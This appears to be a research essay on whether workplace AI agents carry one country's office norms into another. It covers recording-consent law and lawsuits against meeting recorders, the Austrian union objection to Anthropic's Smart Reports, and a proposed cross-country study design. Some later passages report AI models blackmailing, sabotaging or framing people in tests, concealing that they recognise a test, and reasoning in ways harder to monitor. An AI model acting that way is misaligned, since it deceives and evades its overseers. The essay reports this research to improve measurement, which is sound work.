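In many offices, the maker of an AI meeting recorder has already decided whether a supplier is asked before a call is recorded. These products are simple agents that transcribe video calls and send out notes, and some join meetings without anyone starting them. People have sued over them and written rules for them. Unlike the experiments, these disputes come from real workplaces, but they provide little evidence about training because people mostly object to product settings, which don't come from training.

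### Learned norms and product defaults

A learned norm is a tendency that a model acquired in training. A product default is a setting that the vendor built into the software around the model, and it applies until someone changes it. Suppose a recorder in Stuttgart captures a supplier's call without asking him. If the vendor programmed it to record every call, the recording is a product default, and retraining the model on German office data wouldn't change it. But if a general office agent had access to a record button and the clerk told it only to keep good notes, the model chose to record without asking, and its training may well explain that choice.

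Either of these cases could bring a foreign norm into the supplier's dealings with the firm. The supplier can't tell them apart, but the firm sometimes can. If the behaviour stops when an administrator changes a setting and the model stays the same, the vendor's configuration was probably responsible. Vendors also give models written instructions that customers may never see, so an agent instructed to confirm every decision by email could look as if it had learned an American documentation habit. Users bring in norms too, like the American first names in the emails to a Japanese supervisor.

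### Whose consent a recording needs

Ohio's law, like the federal Wiretap Act, requires only one party's consent, so the clerk there can record her call with the valve supplier without telling him. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent. *CA Penal Code § 632* (Justia, 2024) makes it a crime to intentionally record a confidential communication without that consent. California also lets people sue for $5,000 per violation, which helps explain why so many of the lawsuits are there.

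The stricter rule, which requires everyone on a call to consent to recording, can apply to callers in other states. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's supreme court applied it to calls with California clients that a brokerage's staff had recorded in Georgia, where only one party has to consent. If the valve supplier is in Los Angeles, the clerk in Ohio should ask his permission before recording the call.

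Germany also makes unauthorised recording a crime. Section 201 of its Criminal Code, in the official translation published by juris, punishes anyone who records "the privately spoken words of another" without authorisation with up to three years in prison or a fine. Passing the recording to a third party carries the same penalty, and attempts are also punishable. However, prosecutors act only if the victim requests it, and a supplier who never learns of the recording will not make that request.

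According to Heuking's *Legally Compliant Use of AI Transcription Tools in Businesses* (2026), people can consent under section 201 without putting it in writing, by taking part in a meeting that the organiser has clearly marked as transcribed. The GDPR has a separate, stricter test of consent, so by staying on the call the Stuttgart clerk may consent under criminal law but not under data protection law.

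California's norm on recording calls is closer to Germany's than to Ohio's. A recorder that asks everyone on the call for consent would be acceptable in all three places, at least under their laws on recording speech, but one that asks only its own user would be acceptable only in Ohio.

### Recorders that don't ask everyone

Otter, an American meeting recorder, usually asks the host for permission but not the other participants, according to LAist. A lawsuit alleges that if the host has linked an Otter account to the video software, Otter may skip even that request. Users can have Otter email participants in advance, but eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* notes that this feature is off by default. *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, reports that once a single employee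 grants Otter access, it joins every meeting in her calendar, including ones she has declined, and emails the other attendees in her name, which prompts some to sign up.

Otter appears in the list of participants, but Granola takes the sound directly from its user's computer, so nobody else on the call sees it. Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to alert the others, but both are off by default, and the company leaves customers to work out what notice their local law requires. A customer in Stuttgart who keeps these default settings could therefore be committing a crime with every call. Granola says it doesn't save audio, so a defence lawyer might argue that it makes no "audio recording", though Heuking assumes transcription normally involves one.

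The most important ruling so far came in August 2026, when Judge Eumi Lee in California refused to dismiss the main claims against Otter. Otter had argued that it only provides a service to the meeting's host. As Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains, the judge found it plausible that Otter kept conversations for its own purposes, such as developing AI models, and could therefore count as an outside eavesdropper. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower ones, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Otter broke the law.

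The judge also let a federal wiretap claim go ahead, which is more surprising because Otter's user had agreed to the recording. Under federal law, consent is no defense if the recording was made in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Barnes & Thornburg had doubted that this exception would help the people suing Granola, since the region's appeals court requires a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself. In January 2026, a court in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcripts of calls to dental clinics. The plaintiff had relied only on the federal act, as Holland & Knight (2026) points out, although Illinois has a stricter eavesdropping law.

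Telling callers that they are being recorded may not be enough if they aren't told who else is listening. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and was told that the call would be recorded. She alleges that nobody told her that an outside company, SoundHound, was running the voice agent and keeping her words to improve its models. Her position is much like that of the people who write to an agent's user, whom the Irish regulator wanted to protect.

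None of these cases is evidence of carry-over from training data. The plaintiffs object to when the software listens, whom it notifies and what the company does with the transcript, and the vendors decided all of these. The defaults are not American norms either, since many Americans are suing over them and Granola, the most discreet of these products, comes from a London company. The vendors may have chosen them because a recorder sells better when users don't have to ask permission.

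### What German employers are advised to change

*KI-gestützte Transkription von Videokonferenzen* (2026), a guide from the German data protection association GDD, contains a model agreement between an employer and a works council. The agreement reverses most of the recorders' defaults. Transcription stays off until someone starts it, every invitation announces it, and anyone on the call can stop it without giving a reason. Outsiders such as the valve supplier must actively agree beforehand, and the organiser must keep proof of their consent. If the supplier refuses, the meeting goes ahead without the recorder. Organisers must also remove unapproved bots, and the guide names Otter.

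The agreement also restricts documentation. Helping a deaf colleague follow a meeting is a good enough reason to transcribe it, and so is capturing technical details that a human note-taker would probably get wrong, but convenience is not. Staff reviews and works council meetings may not be transcribed. The software deletes each transcript after two weeks unless it has become the official minutes. A recorder that keeps a full transcript of every meeting would document far too much by this standard, and it might do so in Ohio too, given the risk of lawsuits.

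Public bodies may need even more formal rules. For transcribing municipal council meetings, Stuttgart's state data protection regulator, LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2026), relies partly on a local rule that covers each step from making the recording to deleting it.

GDD's document is a template of what advisers consider necessary, and it doesn't show how many firms have adopted it. Still, an employer can make all of these changes through settings, contracts and instructions to staff, without needing a model trained on German data.

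However, the template could affect what future models learn. It requires the vendor's contract to prohibit training general AI models on the meetings unless there is a separate legal basis. Granola uses anonymised data from its free and business plans to improve its models unless each user opts out. If German firms follow the template and American firms keep the default settings, the meeting transcripts available for training will be disproportionately American. These transcripts would contain evidence of hierarchy that emails lack, such as whether a junior analyst interrupts the director or keeps quiet. But there is no sign yet that recorder companies use them to train office agents.

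### Smart Reports and the Austrian objection

A product default can also determine how much of its staff's work with AI an employer sees. On 28 October 2026, Anthropic announced the general release of Smart Reports for business customers of its Claude models (*Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise*, 2026). A manager picks a team and a period of up to 28 days. Claude reads a sample of the team's conversations with it, sorts the work into types, and reports what each type cost and where people got stuck. The report also counts, under "Inefficiencies", the sessions that produced nothing usable and those that were personal or off-topic.

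Anthropic presents smart reports as a way to spread good practice and plan spending. According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, they are off until the customer's account owner enables them. Names stay hidden unless the owner also allows managers to reveal them, and the system logs each time someone does. Personal conversations appear only as a total number and cost. Managers can't ask about health, union activity, whistleblowing or an employee's feelings about a named person. Anthropic also tells customers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions. These defaults remained after the general release, according to InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026). Two of the four customers quoted in the announcement, the Israeli companies Monday and Wix, both praise the reports.

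The Austrian trade union federation objected nine days later. Its digitalisation expert, Sebastian Klocker, warned in a press release that AI must not become a "digital overseer" at work (ÖGB, 2026). He argued that people should look especially closely when companies stress that a system isn't meant to monitor individuals, because employers could use it for that anyway. The federation wants employers to involve works councils before they buy such software, and to tell staff what data they analyse and why.

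Austrian law gives the federation a strong argument. Monitoring that affects human dignity requires an agreement with the works council or, in firms without one, each employee's consent. An Austrian works council has a stronger position than a German one because no conciliation board can approve such monitoring in its place. It is less clear whether Smart Reports affect human dignity when the names are hidden. A court might treat a summary of a department's work more leniently than a list of which employees wasted money and how.

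Klocker is right that Anthropic's restriction on use is only an instruction. Once the owner has allowed names, a manager can open the most expensive sessions and see who ran them, and the log doesn't record what the manager did with the information. In a team of three, a one-paragraph summary of a session might identify the person who ran it even without a name. But the federation doesn't cite any employer that has misused the reports, and some of its legal points, such as the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, concern uses that Anthropic tells customers to avoid.

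The dispute is more than a clash between American and Austrian norms. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, attacked the product in the American press three days before the federation did. The vendor also leaves both reports and names off by default, which is more cautious than American law requires, so an Austrian employer that uses both has chosen to turn them on.

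Anthropic wrote Smart Reports' list of restricted topics, but Claude decides which conversations fall under it, and that decision depends on what the model learned. The entry on union activity includes coworkers discussing pay or working conditions, which American labour law specifically protects. Suppose a clerk in Vienna has Claude help her write to her works council about unpaid overtime. A works council is not a union, so a model trained mainly on text about American workplaces might classify the session as ordinary correspondence and summarise it for her manager. Nobody has reported such a mistake. If one happened, the model's training would be a plausible cause, and the customer couldn't fix it with a setting.

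### Why complaints are a biased sample

A complaint reaches the public only if someone notices the behaviour, objects to it and has a way to be heard. Granola's design makes it unlikely that anyone will notice. Whether people can be heard depends heavily on the country. Californians can sue for a fixed sum, and the Austrian federation represents about 1.2 million employees and has a press office. A back-office worker in Pune who dislikes the same setting may have neither a similar right to sue nor a similar organisation to speak for them. More complaints from Austria than from India would therefore not show that an agent fits Indian offices better.

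Courts also dismiss some complaints. Bleicher and Landis report that in July 2026 a California judge dismissed a case over Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that the assistant had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

Complaints also overrepresent bluntness and intrusion relative to silence, because people notice silence less. An agent that emails a director over a supervisor's head will annoy at least one person, but an overly deferential agent may please everyone until something goes wrong, and few people notice a file note that an agent never wrote. Complaints also can't show how often agents fail, because nobody publishes how many meetings or messages passed without trouble. Even an accurate complaint that an agent seems "too American" would not show whether the cause was training, the vendor's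 instructions or a setting.

A company's own records avoid some of these problems. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who served small American businesses. An AI assistant trained on the company's past chats, especially those of its best performers, suggested replies that the workers could use or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and their customers asked for a manager less often. The English of workers outside the United States also became more fluent.

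The study is good evidence that workplace data can change how people in another country write to customers, but not of carry-over, because the customers were American and the job required an American style. The assistant also only made suggestions, and it was trained on the company's own chats, so the study can't show how an agent trained on other firms' records would behave. The same assistant in a Manila office with Filipino customers would be a much better test, particularly if the researchers recorded when staff rejected its suggestions as too blunt or too familiar.

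## How to measure norms carried across borders

Researchers have already tried many of the methods needed to trace a workplace norm from the law on data collection to an agent's behaviour abroad. The design proposed below combines them. Employees in two countries and an agent all do the same set of office tasks. Researchers then train copies of one model on each country's workplace data to see whether the data explains the agent's habits.

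### Step one: employees do the tasks

Researchers would build a simulated office with a working inbox, calendar and file store, and write roughly ten scenarios for each of the four norms. The invoice for 120 valves would test escalation. A mistake in the director's forecast would test hierarchy, a phone call about a later delivery date would test documentation, and a manager's request to record a supplier would test consent. Accounts clerks in Ohio and Stuttgart would work through the scenarios while the software logged what they did, including whom they wrote to first and whether they confirmed the new date in writing.

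The two groups should be similar in age, seniority and size of employer, since Hofstede's argument for matched groups applies here too. Some tasks, such as adding up an invoice, should involve no custom, just as Cheng and colleagues included prompts to which no norm applied. If the groups differ on those tasks as well, they probably differ in skill or attention.

Using an existing survey as the benchmark would be much cheaper. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* did this with ten personal dilemmas, comparing models' advice with answers to the World Values Survey. On eight of the dilemmas, the advice was clearly more individualist than the survey predicted. When a user wanted to challenge a manager, however, the advice was 0.26 points more deferential than predicted on a five-point scale. This could be an important finding about hierarchy, but the survey question is about authority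 in general, so it doesn't show whether employees in those countries would have challenged the manager.

A separate group of clerks should say how they would want an agent to handle each scenario, because people may expect more deference from software than from a colleague. Researchers could then score the agent against either standard.

### Step two: the agent does the same tasks

Researchers would run the agent through each scenario many times, varying three things independently: the language of the office (English or German), the location given in the agent's instructions (none, Ohio or Stuttgart), and the company's rules (none, a rule that matches local practice, or one that contradicts it). That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 conditions.

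Language and location need separate tests because models respond to them differently. In *When AI Speaks*, every model took account of a stated country. Also using that country's language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's more individualist, but had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. Eriksson and colleagues found that asking in the local language made models' estimates of everyday norms differ more between societies. But in a closer check of four societies, the estimated differences matched the survey better for only two of the four models.

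The language people use at work is also a poor stand-in for where they work. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that countries with different values share languages, and that many people write English professionally without wanting to convey American values. A Stuttgart firm that works in English would therefore be an especially useful test case.

Naming the country may not help either. When Cheng and colleagues named it, Gemini 2 Flash's violations of norms between people fell from 22% to 16%, GPT-4o's stayed at 15%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 4% to 7%. Language models judged what counted as a violation, and human experts had not yet validated their judgments. The proposed design mostly avoids this problem because a log records whom the agent wrote to, so no one has to interpret the agent's tone.

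### The adaptation share

Researchers need a number that shows how far the agent has moved from the source country's practice towards local practice. Let $m$ be the agent's rate of a behaviour in the deployment country, $s$ the rate among employees in the source country, and $d$ the rate among local employees. The adaptation share, a measure proposed here, is

$$a = \frac{m - s}{d - s}$$

Suppose 40% of the clerks in Ohio and 70% of those in Stuttgart take the billing error to the head of purchasing before they write to the supplier. These figures are invented, and the real difference could run the other way. If the agent goes to the head of purchasing in 46% of its runs in the Stuttgart office, then

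$$a = \frac{46 - 40}{70 - 40} = 0.2$$

so the agent has closed a fifth of the gap. A share of 0 means that it behaves like the clerks in Ohio, and a share of 1 that it behaves like those in Stuttgart. Above 1 it overshoots, as GPT-5 did when it exaggerated the difference between American and Japanese attitudes to hierarchy. A negative share means that it is further from Stuttgart's practice than the Ohio clerks are.

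The closest existing measure is Eriksson and colleagues' comparison of how much models' estimates vary between societies with how much the survey results do. But a model could match the amount of variation while misjudging which countries differ and how. The adaptation share covers only two countries at a time, but it does show when a model's estimates for them differ in the wrong direction.

It fails when $s$ and $d$ are close, because it divides by the gap between them. If 43% of the Stuttgart clerks went to the head of purchasing instead of 70%, the same agent would score 2, although its rate would be only three points from that of its local colleagues. Sampling error makes this worse. For independent samples, the standard error is approximately

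$$SE(a) \approx \frac{\sqrt{V_m + (1-a)^2 V_s + a^2 V_d}}{|d-s|}$$

where each $V$ is the sampling variance of a rate, $p(1-p)/n$. With 400 clerks in each country and 400 runs of the agent, the standard error in the first example is about 0.11, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.4. If the gap were only three points and the share still 0.2, the interval would run from about −1.9 to 2.3. Researchers should therefore set a minimum gap in advance, perhaps 15 points, and report only $m - d$ for anything smaller.

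Even a precise and low share doesn't show that the agent learned its habit from Ohio. The agent might go to the head of purchasing in 46% of runs when its office is in Ohio too. In that case it hasn't adapted to Stuttgart, and its fixed rate just happens to fall between the two countries' rates. Researchers should therefore also report how much the agent's rate changes when they change the location.

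The vendor may also have told the agent to settle problems without troubling managers, or graders may have rewarded it for doing so. Testing employees in a third country would help identify coincidental matches. If clerks in Osaka also went to the head of purchasing 46% of the time, the agent's rate would fit Japan better than the United States, and there would be little reason to attribute it to American data.

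### Step three: copies of one model

To find out whether workplace data causes the habit, researchers have to control the training. They would train one copy of a base model on workplace records from Ohio and another copy of the same base model on the same amount of data from Stuttgart, with the same kinds of tasks and the same training method. A third copy would get no workplace data. They would then test all three on the Stuttgart scenarios.

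Suppose the Ohio copy goes to the head of purchasing in 44% of runs and the Stuttgart copy in 59%. The 15-point difference is half the gap between the two groups of clerks, and only the data or chance can explain it. Researchers could estimate the role of chance by training each copy several times from different random starting points.

The records would also differ in language, currency and names, and such cues can change how a model behaves. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* reports that models fine-tuned on obsolete bird names behaved as if it were the 19th century. A model trained on German invoices might similarly follow a general idea of German offices that it picked up from the web, and learn nothing from what the clerks did. To test for this, researchers could train another copy of the model on the Ohio records, translated into German with the names and currency changed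 but the clerks' decisions left as they were. If this copy behaved like the one trained on real Stuttgart records, the cues would be the likely cause.

If real Stuttgart records are too hard to get, researchers could hire clerks in both places to do the same staged tasks. The two datasets would be easy to compare but would contain few private exchanges between colleagues.

Comparing all-American with all-German data would also exaggerate the law's effect, since no commercial developer would train an agent only on German records. Researchers should therefore train further copies on mixtures, with perhaps 2%, 10% and 50% German records, and estimate which mixture developers would collect under different laws. If the Digital Omnibus passes, they could make this estimate from developers' disclosures of what they collected before and after. If the law raised the German share from 2% to 10%, and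 copies trained on those two mixtures differed by three points, the change in the law would have closed a tenth of the 30-point gap.

### The nearest precedents

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest to this third step. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. They then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black raters.

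Ali and colleagues trained copies of a model on ratings from different groups of people. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings, and copies trained on women's ratings were about three points less toxic than copies trained on men's. The people who grade a model's answers can therefore change its behaviour even when everything else stays the same. However, the effects were small, and the models wrote answers rather than doing office work. Ali and colleagues had raters in the United States and Germany, but they didn't train one copy on American ratings and another on German ones.

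Other researchers have found ways to hold the remaining factors constant. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compares models that all started from Qwen3.5-27B but learned about cultures from different sources, such as survey answers, AI-written questions and responses rated by people. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) used 24,324 multiple-choice examples from 14 countries, with 1,410 to 1,860 from each.

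*Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), a study of how well models detect stereotypes, fine-tuned models on matched sets of English and Dutch dialogues at four sizes, from 10,000 to 200,000 dialogues. Varying the amount of workplace data in the same way would also show how much is needed to change a habit. But an OpenAI model wrote the English dialogues, and the Dutch set is a re-creation of them, so comparing the two shows more about language than about how people in the two countries behave. None of these studies trained agents on records of people at work.

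### How far a trained habit spreads

Carry-over would matter much more if training on invoices also changed how an agent handled refunds, meetings and job applicants. The best evidence on this comes from research on misbehaviour rather than office customs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

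Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on conversations in which an AI advises people about their own ethical dilemmas. These conversations don't resemble the tests, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, and the model trained on them did better on a broader audit. In related experiments, training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs had effects that lasted through later reinforcement learning.

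If office habits spread in the same way, recordings that show only what clerks did will have less influence than material that also explains why. This complicates the third step, because a language model supplying the reasoning, as in the OpenCUA project, might give the clerks in Ohio and Stuttgart the same motives and erase a real difference. Researchers should ask the clerks for their own reasons, then train some copies with those reasons and some without.

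The result may also depend on what the base model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues found in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on different documents about how they should behave. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on several base models, because the same Stuttgart records might change one model a lot and another hardly at all.

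The effects of training may not usually spread widely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The effects in Ali and colleagues' experiment were also narrow, since training on women's toxicity ratings didn't change the models' emotional awareness. But when Arif and colleagues taught models to resist false claims about national customs, the models also resisted such claims about countries missing from the training examples.

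The scenarios should move away from the training data in stages, starting with new invoices, then other accounting work, then tasks that no clerk in the records did. If the Ohio and Stuttgart copies differ only on invoices, a company could probably fix the problem with one instruction about them.

### Threats to validity

Translation can create a difference between countries or hide one. "Head of purchasing" may suggest a distant executive in one country and someone at the next desk in the other. Ali and colleagues translated their material by machine and had a native speaker check that it meant the same, a sensible minimum. Writing half of the scenarios in each country and translating in both directions would be better. Comparing countries that share a language, such as Germany and Austria, avoids most of the problem. Eriksson and colleagues gave the same Arabic survey to people in Algeria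 and Saudi Arabia, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries.

Even a well-translated scenario can pose different problems in different countries. For example, a clerk in Stuttgart who asks before recording a supplier may only be obeying the law. Researchers should therefore ask clerks after each task what they thought was at stake. If the explanations differ between countries, researchers should report that scenario separately.

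National averages can also hide variation within a country. In Ali and colleagues' study, people who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases, though a difference of even one point on a five-point scale counted as disagreement. A local rate of 70% could combine firms where nearly everyone goes to the head of purchasing with firms where hardly anyone does. The clerks should come from many firms, and the gap between countries should be larger than the usual gap between firms in one country.

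An agent can also know what most people do and still misrepresent the population. If it always chose the majority's option in Stuttgart, its rate would be 100% and its adaptation share would be 2. *Aligned but Flattened* treats this problem as a trade-off between matching a culture and preserving its diversity. A consistent agent may be better for a single firm, but if thousands of firms use the same agent, their practices could become more alike.

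Models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An agent that recognises a test of cultural sensitivity might follow German office norms, for example, more closely than it would in ordinary work.

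Reading an agent's written reasoning won't reliably show whether it behaves differently in simulations than in real use. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Comparing simulated runs with logs from firms that already use the agent would be a better check. If the agent went to the head of purchasing in 46% of simulated runs but only 20% of similar real cases, the simulation would be a poor guide. Researchers should also keep some scenarios secret, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of a test improved the score without improving the results of separate audits.

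Finally, the base model may already have learned from American office records that its developer never disclosed. Both copies would share that training, so comparing them would still be fair. But adding Ohio data might seem to have little effect because the model had already learned the same habits. A base model whose developer publishes all its training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo, would reduce this uncertainty, though it would be less capable than the agents that companies buy.

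### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can carry out the first two steps on almost any agent they can buy, but for the third they need to know what the developer trained it on. For each set of workplace data, the developer would have to disclose the country where the people worked, the country of their employer or client, their occupations and language, how the data was collected, and how much weight it had in training. The developer should also state where the people who wrote and graded tasks learned their jobs, and vendors should publish the instructions they build into the product.

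In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) note that dataset descriptions typically omit labels for culture and place. They had a language model add such labels to 5.6 million examples from public datasets, so labelling at scale is feasible. They found explicit cultural content in 51% of the finance texts in a pretraining dataset, but in only 7% of the finance prompts in an instruction-training dataset and 6% in an alignment dataset.

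These labels would not be enough to study carry-over, because they record which place a text is about, not where it came from. For the later stages of training, Sahu and colleagues labelled only the prompts, because they assumed that a prompt with cultural content would get an answer with cultural content. A prompt that asks an agent to handle an invoice would probably get no cultural label, although the right response depends on local custom. Information about origin has to come from whoever collected the data.

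Developers could publish percentages by country and occupation without revealing much of what they may consider trade secrets, and an outside auditor could check the underlying records in confidence. A developer could also run the third step itself and publish the difference between the copies, which would be more informative than a list of sources.

### Testing remedies

The same scenarios can show which remedies work. Researchers would calculate the adaptation share before and after each remedy, starting with cultural prompting because it costs almost nothing. It can be hard to improve on by training a model. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) compared how well models in 25 set-ups matched the topics that interest people in different countries. Only two of the fine-tuned models did better than simple prompts, and even the best match was moderate. Fine-tuning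 did, though, bring the models' writing style closer to people's in every country.

Written local rules may work better, particularly if the prompt also gives the agent's location. For countries outside the English-speaking group, models in Arif and colleagues' tests followed a norm that conflicted with their usual behavior in 61% to 67% of cases when the prompt stated only the norm, and in 88% to 92% when it also named the country. A firm in Stuttgart might therefore get better results by stating its location alongside its purchasing rules. But a rule about invoices may not help with refunds, so the test should include situations that the rules don't mention.

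Training on more local data is the most expensive remedy. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on real German records that a firm had collected under an agreement with its works council, and another copy on the same amount of work staged by German contractors. If both copies adapted equally well, developers would have little reason to record employees. If the real records worked better for escalation but not for hierarchy, the cause might be that the works council had excluded chat messages. If so, the firm and the council would know how much that restriction had limited the agent's adaptation to local norms of hierarchy.

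Any remedy could also make the agent worse elsewhere. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 63 simulated people from China, Slovakia and the United States, fine-tuned models on the five they represented worst, and checked whether this harmed results for the other 58. Researchers who adapt an agent to Stuttgart should likewise rerun it in the Ohio office to check that it still notices the missing valves.

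Not every company should aim for a share of 1. Clerks in Stuttgart might go to the head of purchasing only because they are afraid to write to suppliers themselves, and they might prefer an agent that writes directly. In that case, what they say they want from an agent would be a better target than what they do themselves.
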